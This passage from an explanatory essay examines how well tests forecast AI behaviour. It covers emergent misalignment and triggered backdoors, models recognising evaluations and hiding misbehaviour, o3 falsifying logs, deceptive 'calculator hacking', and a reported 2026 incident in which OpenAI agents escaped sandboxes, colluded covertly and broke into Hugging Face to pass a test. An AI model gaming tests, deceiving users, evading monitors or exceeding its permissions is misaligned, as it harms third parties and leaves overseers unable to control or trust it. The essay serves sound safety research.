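| Secure code for the same kinds of request | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | Almost none |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Very little, though the model complied with such requests |

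Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the examples. Writing code with a security hole is malicious when the hole is hidden in a beginner's program, but not when the code is for a security class.

The effect is stronger in more capable models. It is nearly absent in some weaker ones, and its rate reaches about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, which came after GPT-4o. A developer who first tried the insecure code on an older model might have wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

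The researchers had full direct control of the model. They chose every training example and could delete the model at any time. But training gave them only indirect control over its behaviour, and they didn't foresee how these examples would change it.

### Whether experts expected the result

The team found the effect by accident. According to Evans, they were studying whether models could describe their own habits, and noticed that the ones trained on insecure code rated themselves as poorly aligned. Jan Betley then asked them some open-ended questions and got the first alarming answers.

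After the announcement, some people on Twitter said the result was obvious. According to the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans replied that his team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the result, and that those researchers hadn't expected it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by another research group, cites the survey as evidence of an "alarming gap" in people's understanding of alignment.

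The survey is weaker evidence than such citations suggest. Evans described it in the Twitter thread announcing the result, but it isn't in the main text of the *Nature* article, where the only related statement is that the findings surprised even researchers in the field. He called it "a little survey" in Qureshi's *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from mid-2026. He didn't say there, or in the interview with Filan, how many people took part or what share of them were wrong.

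Evans has another argument that doesn't depend on the survey. He told Qureshi he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted the effect, and he thinks the original GPT-4, already about two years old when the result appeared, might have shown it. If so, other researchers had plenty of time to find it. This seems enough to conclude that the field didn't expect the result, but not to say how badly a careful forecaster would have done if asked directly.

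### What researchers found inside the models

Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity down into many separate features, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. Fine-tuning on bad examples had strengthened several features that correspond to bad characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly, and the researchers could use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

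Evans gave Filan an intuitive explanation of why this might happen. The original model represents its assistant as helpful, and such an assistant is unlikely to hide security flaws in people's code. Training has to make that behaviour likely, and one way is to make the assistant more malicious in general. The model could instead learn to be malicious only about code, but an assistant who is otherwise honest and kind would be a strange character, with few examples in its training text. Once the model reliably writes insecure code, further training changes it little, which may be why most of its other answers stay normal.

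Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later tested the explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by changing features directly in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or bring a misaligned model nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

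This is progress in understanding, because it identifies something researchers can turn up or down with the expected result. But they can make the comparison only after a model has had the training. It may reveal a problem before release, as a test for sycophancy would have at OpenAI, but it doesn't show the developer which training data to avoid.

### Forecasting the effect before training

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict fine-tuning's effect on alignment mainly from the training data.

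The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each test used 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. A forecaster had to estimate how likely a given dataset was to noticeably increase a given failure in a given model. The final test used the five most capable models, along with datasets the forecaster hadn't been trained on.

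Their forecaster combines four signals:

- how often this kind of failure had followed fine-tuning in other cases
- how consistently the data push towards this failure, as judged by a language model that has read a sample
- how strongly the data push towards their worst failure of any kind
- how often the model already picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning

A simple statistical formula turns these signals into a probability, relying mostly on the third. This fits the persona explanation, since a model that takes on a bad character should fail in many ways at once. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

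| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, asked about its own future behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| A language model trained on past cases | 0.68 |
| The four-signal forecaster | 0.80 |

A score of 0.80 shows that some of the earlier unpredictability came from ignorance that research could reduce. The forecasts are still rough, however. About 22 per cent of the test cases led to a failure, so always answering "22 per cent" would give an average squared error of about 0.172, compared with the forecaster's 0.134.

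Chen and colleagues also measured its accuracy as a yes-or-no judge on a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, and it was right 69.7 per cent of the time. A thousand cases like those in the main test would include 220 failures. If it recognises failures and non-failures equally well, it would flag about 390 of the thousand cases, including about 153 of the failures, and miss the other 67. A developer could use such a tool to decide what to inspect first, but not to declare data safe.

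The researchers then used the signals to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data. On the multiple-choice test, all four models they tried were less misaligned than when trained on the unfiltered data. In open-ended conversations with one of the models, the benefit was too small to be sure of. The researchers tested only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. OpenAI's April update included reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether the method would have predicted the updated model's flattery.

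### Whether the effect can be reversed

Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour. That would make emergent misalignment almost as easy to undo as the GPT-4o update, but later results are less encouraging.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding instructions during training that make the bad behaviour acceptable in that setting. All three reduced misalignment on standard questions, but the models could still give broadly misaligned answers when a question resembled the bad examples.

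Evans told Qureshi about a model his team had trained on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included a harmful ingredient. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but something like stealing cargo from ships when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

Such a remedy may leave people less able to use the controls they have. A developer can withdraw the recipe model at any time, but she has no reason to until someone happens to ask it about the sea, and tests can easily miss a trigger nobody has thought of. Looking inside the model might help, but Evans said that current methods don't work well for judging a model's alignment from its internal structure alone.

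*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions both the remedy and the explanation. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure models almost immediately, but much of this depended on the good and bad examples having responses of different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect.

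### Explanations that came after the surprise

A sceptic could say that researchers explained this surprise only after seeing it, and that the next one will be different. Evans told Qureshi that nobody fully understands why the effect occurs or why it varies so much between models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

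Some later findings also went against what the first experiments suggested. In the 2025 work, a model trained to comply with harmful requests showed very little broad misalignment. Anthropic uses models with a similar purpose internally to learn what its systems could do without safeguards. According to Evans, it emerged in 2026 that some of these models had some misalignment that Anthropic hadn't intended or noticed. Anyone relying on the earlier result would probably have expected them to show very little.

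There is also evidence against the suggestion about malicious intentions. *Position* (2026) reports on models trained only to express unusual but harmless preferences. One gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time and another 4.5 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent in an earlier study that used malicious code. Evans, discussing similar data, suggested that recommending terrible films may be the closest a bad character can get to being bad when the subject is films. That may be right, but an explanation flexible enough to fit such results afterwards isn't yet much use for predicting which data are safe.

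Researchers don't agree on what to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. A forecast of the overall rate would be too coarse for a developer worried mainly about deception.

In at least one case, the idea of a persona came before the result. Evans's team wondered whether harmless data could produce a bad character, so they trained a model on 90 innocent facts that together fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views, though the training data contained no politics. The team was looking for this result, so it didn't surprise them as the first one had. But Evans said they had adjusted the set-up to make it work, which makes it less impressive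 as a prediction. They found a related effect by accident, when models trained on old names for birds began to answer as if they were living in the nineteenth century.

The forecasts by Chen and colleagues are a better answer to the sceptic, because they concerned models and data outside the forecaster's training. But the researchers had to name each kind of failure first, and nobody in 2024 would have thought to ask whether training on insecure code would make a model praise Nazis. Chen and colleagues propose a harder test: leaving some kinds of failure out of the forecaster's training and checking whether it still flags data that cause them.

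## Forecasting behaviour in use from behaviour in tests

Chen and colleagues checked their forecasts against multiple-choice tests. A developer about to release a model needs to forecast how it will behave with millions of people, which is harder, and she usually has only test results to go on. She still has full direct control, because she can hold the model back, but she has to predict what it will do to know whether she should.

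### How little a clean test shows

Suppose that a harmful behaviour occurs once in 10 million queries, where a query is a single request to the model. The chance of seeing it at least once in a test of 100,000 queries is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

so 99 such tests in a hundred would find nothing. If people then sent the model a billion queries a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day.

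The tester doesn't know the true failure rate, and a test with no failures only gives her an upper limit on it. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 100,000 trials without a failure, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At a billion queries a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, she would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

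A hundred flattering answers in a billion would be an excellent record, but even one answer that gave usable instructions for a chemical weapon might be too many.

### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can learn more from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to eliciting a harmful behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to that query. For example, a model may refuse a request for dangerous information nearly every time but comply once in a thousand tries.

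Most of the risk comes from the few most dangerous queries. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The researchers found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln p_n \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where they fit the constants $C$ and $\beta$ to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, gives some reason to expect a curve of this shape.

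In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous query in a hundred works once in $10^6$ tries, and the most dangerous in a thousand works once in $10^4$. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, and under the formula each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies it by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one works | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
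| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

The tester in this example would probably never have seen the model do anything wrong, yet she could predict that someone among a million users will find a query that makes it misbehave fairly often.

A forecaster can also add up the risk over all queries. If each of a million queries has an independent one-in-a-million chance of drawing out the behaviour, the probability that at least one will do so is about 63 per cent.

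Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they measured how dangerous a query was by the probability that the model being tested would respond with one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this directly from the model's word-by-word probabilities. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

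Across all these settings, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. The method was usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the 28 per cent of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

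It did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, and forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. They note that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

The largest step they checked was about a thousandfold. They expect the curve to extend to billions of queries, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold step, about a thousand times larger than the largest they checked.

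The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from, and a test may produce none if the behaviour has a narrow trigger and the test contains nothing like that trigger. Evans's recipe model, which added harmful ingredients only to seafood dishes, might have given no sign of this in a test without seafood.

Finally, the forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same mix as queries in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the mix changes. They point out that attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it, but they hope past queries will often resemble future ones. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use.

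### Whether models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists it as a key development of the past year. A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, and may mention it without behaving differently, so researchers have to measure recognition, mentions and changes in behaviour separately.

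*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It showed them 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions, chosen to suit that model, about each record. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

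The scores depend partly on details that have nothing to do with testing. For example, every model in the study rated text written by Claude as more like real use than text written by other models. The models were also answering a direct question, so the study doesn't show how often they would have considered the possibility of a test without being asked.

Researchers can look for unprompted awareness in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The figures in the table come from Li and colleagues' review of earlier work, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, and the news site Forkast. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with the model.

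| Model | What the reasoning mentioned | How often | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Being in an evaluation | Up to a third of runs in Apollo's scheming tests | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Being in an evaluation | From 20% to 80% over the course of training | Li and colleagues |
| OpenAI o3, before safety training | Being in an alignment test | From 2% to 20.6% over part of its training | OpenAI |
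| GPT-5 | How its work would be graded | 48% of samples | Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.5, a version from during development | Being in an alignment test | 43% of samples | Forkast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Being in an alignment test | 16% of samples | Forkast |

The tests differ, so the rows don't form a trend. The figures for o3 are the most informative about where the awareness comes from. They rose during reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests, so nobody was deliberately teaching the model to spot them. In one test, o3 learned that a high score would stop OpenAI from releasing it, and its reasoning about being tested increased as training went on. That reasoning didn't increase in a version where a low score would stop the release.

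GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise just as many tests as GPT-5.5 but mention fewer of them, which could explain the fall from 43 to 16 per cent. Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising tests and mentioning them in six models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They used 16 pairs of prompts to derive a simple measure of that activity, which distinguished test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to a set of honesty test questions contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the measure hardly predicted which answers contained one. The measure may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and real conversations, but a model could also use those differences to recognise a test.

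OpenAI had a similar difficulty with a test in which o3 could falsify a log. Between the end of the training described above and o3's release, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of samples to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or was still influenced by grading and oversight but had stopped writing about them.

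### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes tests for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained o3 to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

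But the training also made o3 more aware of being tested, so the researchers edited its chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and rarer when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only the reasoning had changed.

The researchers also tested the trained model on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. Deception fell by about half, from 31.4 per cent to 14.2 per cent, compared with a thirtyfold fall in the other tests. OpenAI warns that the two results came from different methods and aren't directly comparable. Still, a gap like this would be expected if some of the improvement depended on the model detecting that it was being tested.

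Other results suggest that recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and one by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. OpenAI's data on o3 partly fit these findings. In several alignment tests, the model's misaligned actions stayed common or became more common while its reasoning about oversight increased.

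A model may even behave worse in a test it recognises. Li and colleagues mention that it might misbehave because it can see that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The test would then make the model look more dangerous than it is.

A simple calculation shows why recognition and reaction both matter. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test. If it recognises a share $d$ of tests, and behaves well in a share $s$ of those cases where it would otherwise have misbehaved, testers will see a rate of

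$$1\% \times (1 - ds)$$

| Tests recognised ($d$) | Misbehaviour suppressed when recognised ($s$) | Rate seen in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 100% | 0.95% |

A model that recognises nearly every test may still be easy to forecast if recognising a test seldom changes its behaviour. But $s$ is hard to measure, because this requires knowing how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

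Heidari and colleagues report that in early 2026 an outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Declining seems right, because a low rate of misbehaviour in the tests would have reassured people who had no way of knowing whether it applied outside them.

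Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes reduce $s$ directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. However, they knew what the hidden behaviour was because they had trained it in. Researchers can instead reduce $d$ by making tests that the model can't recognise.

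### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI published an attempt at this in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Take recent conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply.
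3. Have another language model check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and search them for new ones.
4. Use the rates found as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The last step let OpenAI find out how wrong its forecasts were. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with models in the GPT-5 series, from users who allow their data to be used this way. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as writing banned sexual content or lying about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

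When GPT-5.2 judged whether records came from tests, it labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones (5.12 per cent of the time, compared with 5.38 per cent). It correctly identified ordinary tests 99 to 100 per cent of the time, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

The forecasts were fairly good. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts were at least that close. Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means no such relation. The method also predicted the direction of large changes correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. That isn't surprising,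 since OpenAI had chosen those prompts because earlier models handled them badly. In its system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average use.

The correlation of 0.91 makes the method look better than it is, though. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and most don't change greatly from one model to the next. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would show each kind as often as GPT-5.2 did would therefore have worked about as well overall. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this assumption, but the results didn't support that prediction. The method was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half. Developers most need to forecast these large changes, but they don't know beforehand which kinds will change this much.

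The forecast for "calculator hacking" was too low by a factor of 21. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this to the user as a search. The method predicted it in 1.7 replies per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, and say that without those differences the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

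Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, also provides some evidence that replaying conversations can reveal a failure nobody has thought of, which the forecasters of emergent misalignment couldn't do. When the researchers later replayed conversations with that model, their automatic search found the behaviour, so they could have known about it before release. But this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common and found in hindsight.

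Replays are harder with agents. A coding agent may open files and contact other computers hundreds of times in one session, and letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate those systems' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past responses and read-only access to some live services.

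People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI notes in a companion study that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects.

Very rare failures remain a problem. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of a million. In principle, Jones and colleagues' extrapolation could start from replayed conversations, which would make its assumption about the mix of queries more plausible, but neither study tried this.

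Replays also cover only situations that have already arisen. A model that can't tell a replayed ordinary chat from a live one might still recognise that a sudden chance to copy itself to an outside server is a test. No company has a collection of real conversations that include such chances, and old conversations may not give a new model any opportunity to use abilities that older models lacked.

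### A score for loss of control

For behaviour that has never happened in real use, researchers have to invent the situations. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, ask whether many small tests can predict what a model will do in more elaborate ones. They measure 13 aspects of a model with 29 sets of tasks and group them into three factors:

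- misaligned motive, such as self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy
- the capability to do harm, for example through cyberattacks or by acting for a long time without help
- evasion of monitoring, which includes deception, sabotage and awareness of its situation

They multiply the three factors to get a score. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12, and a zero on any factor would make the score zero. The 13 models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

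The researchers compared these scores with behaviour in 400 simulated cases, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could shut down a rival program. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, didn't detect it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between overall score and average failure rate was 0.84. Across all pairs of model and scenario, using scenario-specific scores, it was 0.57.

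Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line forecast accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in the averages and 32 per cent in the individual pairings. The score is therefore fairly useful for predicting which models fail more often overall, but much less useful for predicting which will fail where. The correlation for the averages is also uncertain because it rests on only thirteen models. If the models were independent, its 95 per cent range would run from about 0.54 to 0.95, but five of them belong to the same Qwen family, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

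Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor, and calculated its score from those same aspects. In at least one of their examples, the system prompt told the agent to hide a copy of some malicious code. An agent that obeyed was dangerous, but it may have been following a bad instruction more than acting on a motive of its own.

Some evidence suggests that the score identifies causes of failure. When the researchers fine-tuned one model against the motives on which it scored badly, its failure rate in the scenarios fell from 32 to 25 per cent, with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model brought the rate down to 22 per cent. A developer could use such results to decide what to work on first.

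A correlation between two sets of tests can't show how often a behaviour will occur in real use. The correlation of 0.84 would be the same if every model's real failure rate were ten times its simulated rate, or a tenth of it. It could support a ranking of models by risk if whatever makes a model fail in the simulations also makes it fail outside them.

Suppose a fourteenth model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them. Its low score and low failure rate would fit the pattern well, and adding it to the study could even raise the correlation, but both results would be misleading about how the model behaves in use. Agreement between tests doesn't rule this out, because the model's ability to recognise tests would affect both results.

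The measurements give some reason to think that none of the 13 models was of this kind. On average, the models scored 0.71 for awareness of their situation, but only 0.18 for deliberately underperforming and 0.21 for sabotage. As in the studies of evaluation awareness, models recognised tests much more often than they acted on that knowledge. But a model that concealed its behaviour well would also score low on concealment.

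### Tests that nobody can responsibly run

Uuk and colleagues, whose definition of loss of control includes losing the ability to predict a system, asked how well evidence from tests carries over to real use. They rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, covering eight properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would apply outside the experiment (*external validity*). No study rated high on external validity.

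They judge loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, which describes the evidence and is not an estimate that the risk is small. They also found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, which seems to conflict with the high rates of test recognition reported since. But the studies they reviewed mostly examined whether models know facts about themselves, and couldn't separate this knowledge from memorised text. Recognising a test is a narrower skill, and most of the evidence for it comes from newer models.

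Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be impossible to achieve in responsible research on the most dangerous properties. Researchers could learn whether an agent would take a real chance to escape only by giving it that chance. Huang and colleagues give a similar reason for relying on contained simulations, since people could fully observe a real loss of control only after containment had failed.

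OpenAI's replays show that tests can predict ordinary misbehaviour in real use, because a company can release the model, count the failures and correct its forecasting method for next time. The harm from each wrong forecast is usually survivable. Developers would have no chance to correct their method after a failure that nobody could reverse, so for such failures they have to rely on forecasts they have never been able to check against real use.

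Coarse prediction from tests therefore seems to hold as long as the system doesn't respond to being tested. A developer can then reduce uncertainty with more queries, a better mix of queries or a better curve. If the system does respond, a bigger test doesn't help. A forecast for a thousand coin tosses fails when one cause can change all the results at once, and a model's belief that it is being tested could be such a cause. It could keep a behaviour out of a million test answers as easily as out of one.

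## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: agents nobody expected to act together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that knew they were in a test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how to get a passing score. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use, but these agents behaved worse. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI could have stopped them at any point, but it didn't discover what they had done until a week after the attack ended.

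Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The second account describes what the agents did and what their written reasoning contained. Two of the researchers work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

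### What OpenAI expected the agents to do

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

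OpenAI expected each agent to work alone on its own task inside a *sandbox* (a virtual computer sealed off from its surroundings) and either solve it or fail. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw.

These expectations seem to have rested more on barriers than on predictions of what the agents would try. Based on its "understanding of the threat at the time", OpenAI had designed its network controls to block unauthorised connections and record what each model did. But many agents needed to install software, so their sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied it. Agents that OpenAI thought of as separate were all using this service.

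### From a missing file to an attack

On 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't get, so it left the first message in the shared service, asking whether another agent had the file. Other agents found notes like this and left their own. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it now thinks they carried the habit over to situations where that tool was switched off.

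In early July, OpenAI wiped the service after an outage, which erased the messages. It then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents also got out of their test environment and onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, where they obtained passwords and other credentials, some private data and four private collections of code. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

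Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in once it was under way. As in the flash crash, nobody had planned what the programs did together, but these agents divided up the work on purpose, which the trading programs did not. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents could also veto a plan or ask others to hold off, though this sometimes worked badly. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

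Hugging Face could not switch these agents off, but it shut them out of its own systems on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through security warnings. To reconstruct what the attackers had done, it had to analyse a very long record of their actions, which it later counted at about 17,600 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

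At that point Hugging Face still didn't know whose model had attacked it, and it couldn't stop the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI could stop the agents but didn't know that they were responsible for the attack.

### When OpenAI could have stopped them

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before 20 July, when they found evidence that the company's own agents were the likely source of the attack.

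| Date in 2026 | What staff at OpenAI knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
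| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known route and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving the service | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence connected the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the test completely |

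Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warnings. The company partly agrees. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who decided how to handle the July outage didn't know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Other staff had seen the board in May and June.

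Monitoring also failed in a more ordinary way. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had mainly used this on its staff's coding agents, not on research tests like ExploitGym. Nothing alerted OpenAI's staff to the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert that led them to it came six days after the attack ended and concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

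OpenAI's ability to intervene was less impaired. It could end the agents' runs, and its report doesn't describe any agent preventing this. Many of the agents leading the attack stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know what it was, so much of the attack may have ended by accident.

Still, OpenAI's control was becoming less secure. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters and credentials for its security monitoring software. Ending a run also didn't remove what the agent had left behind. Agents running on a different model found material from the earlier attack in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

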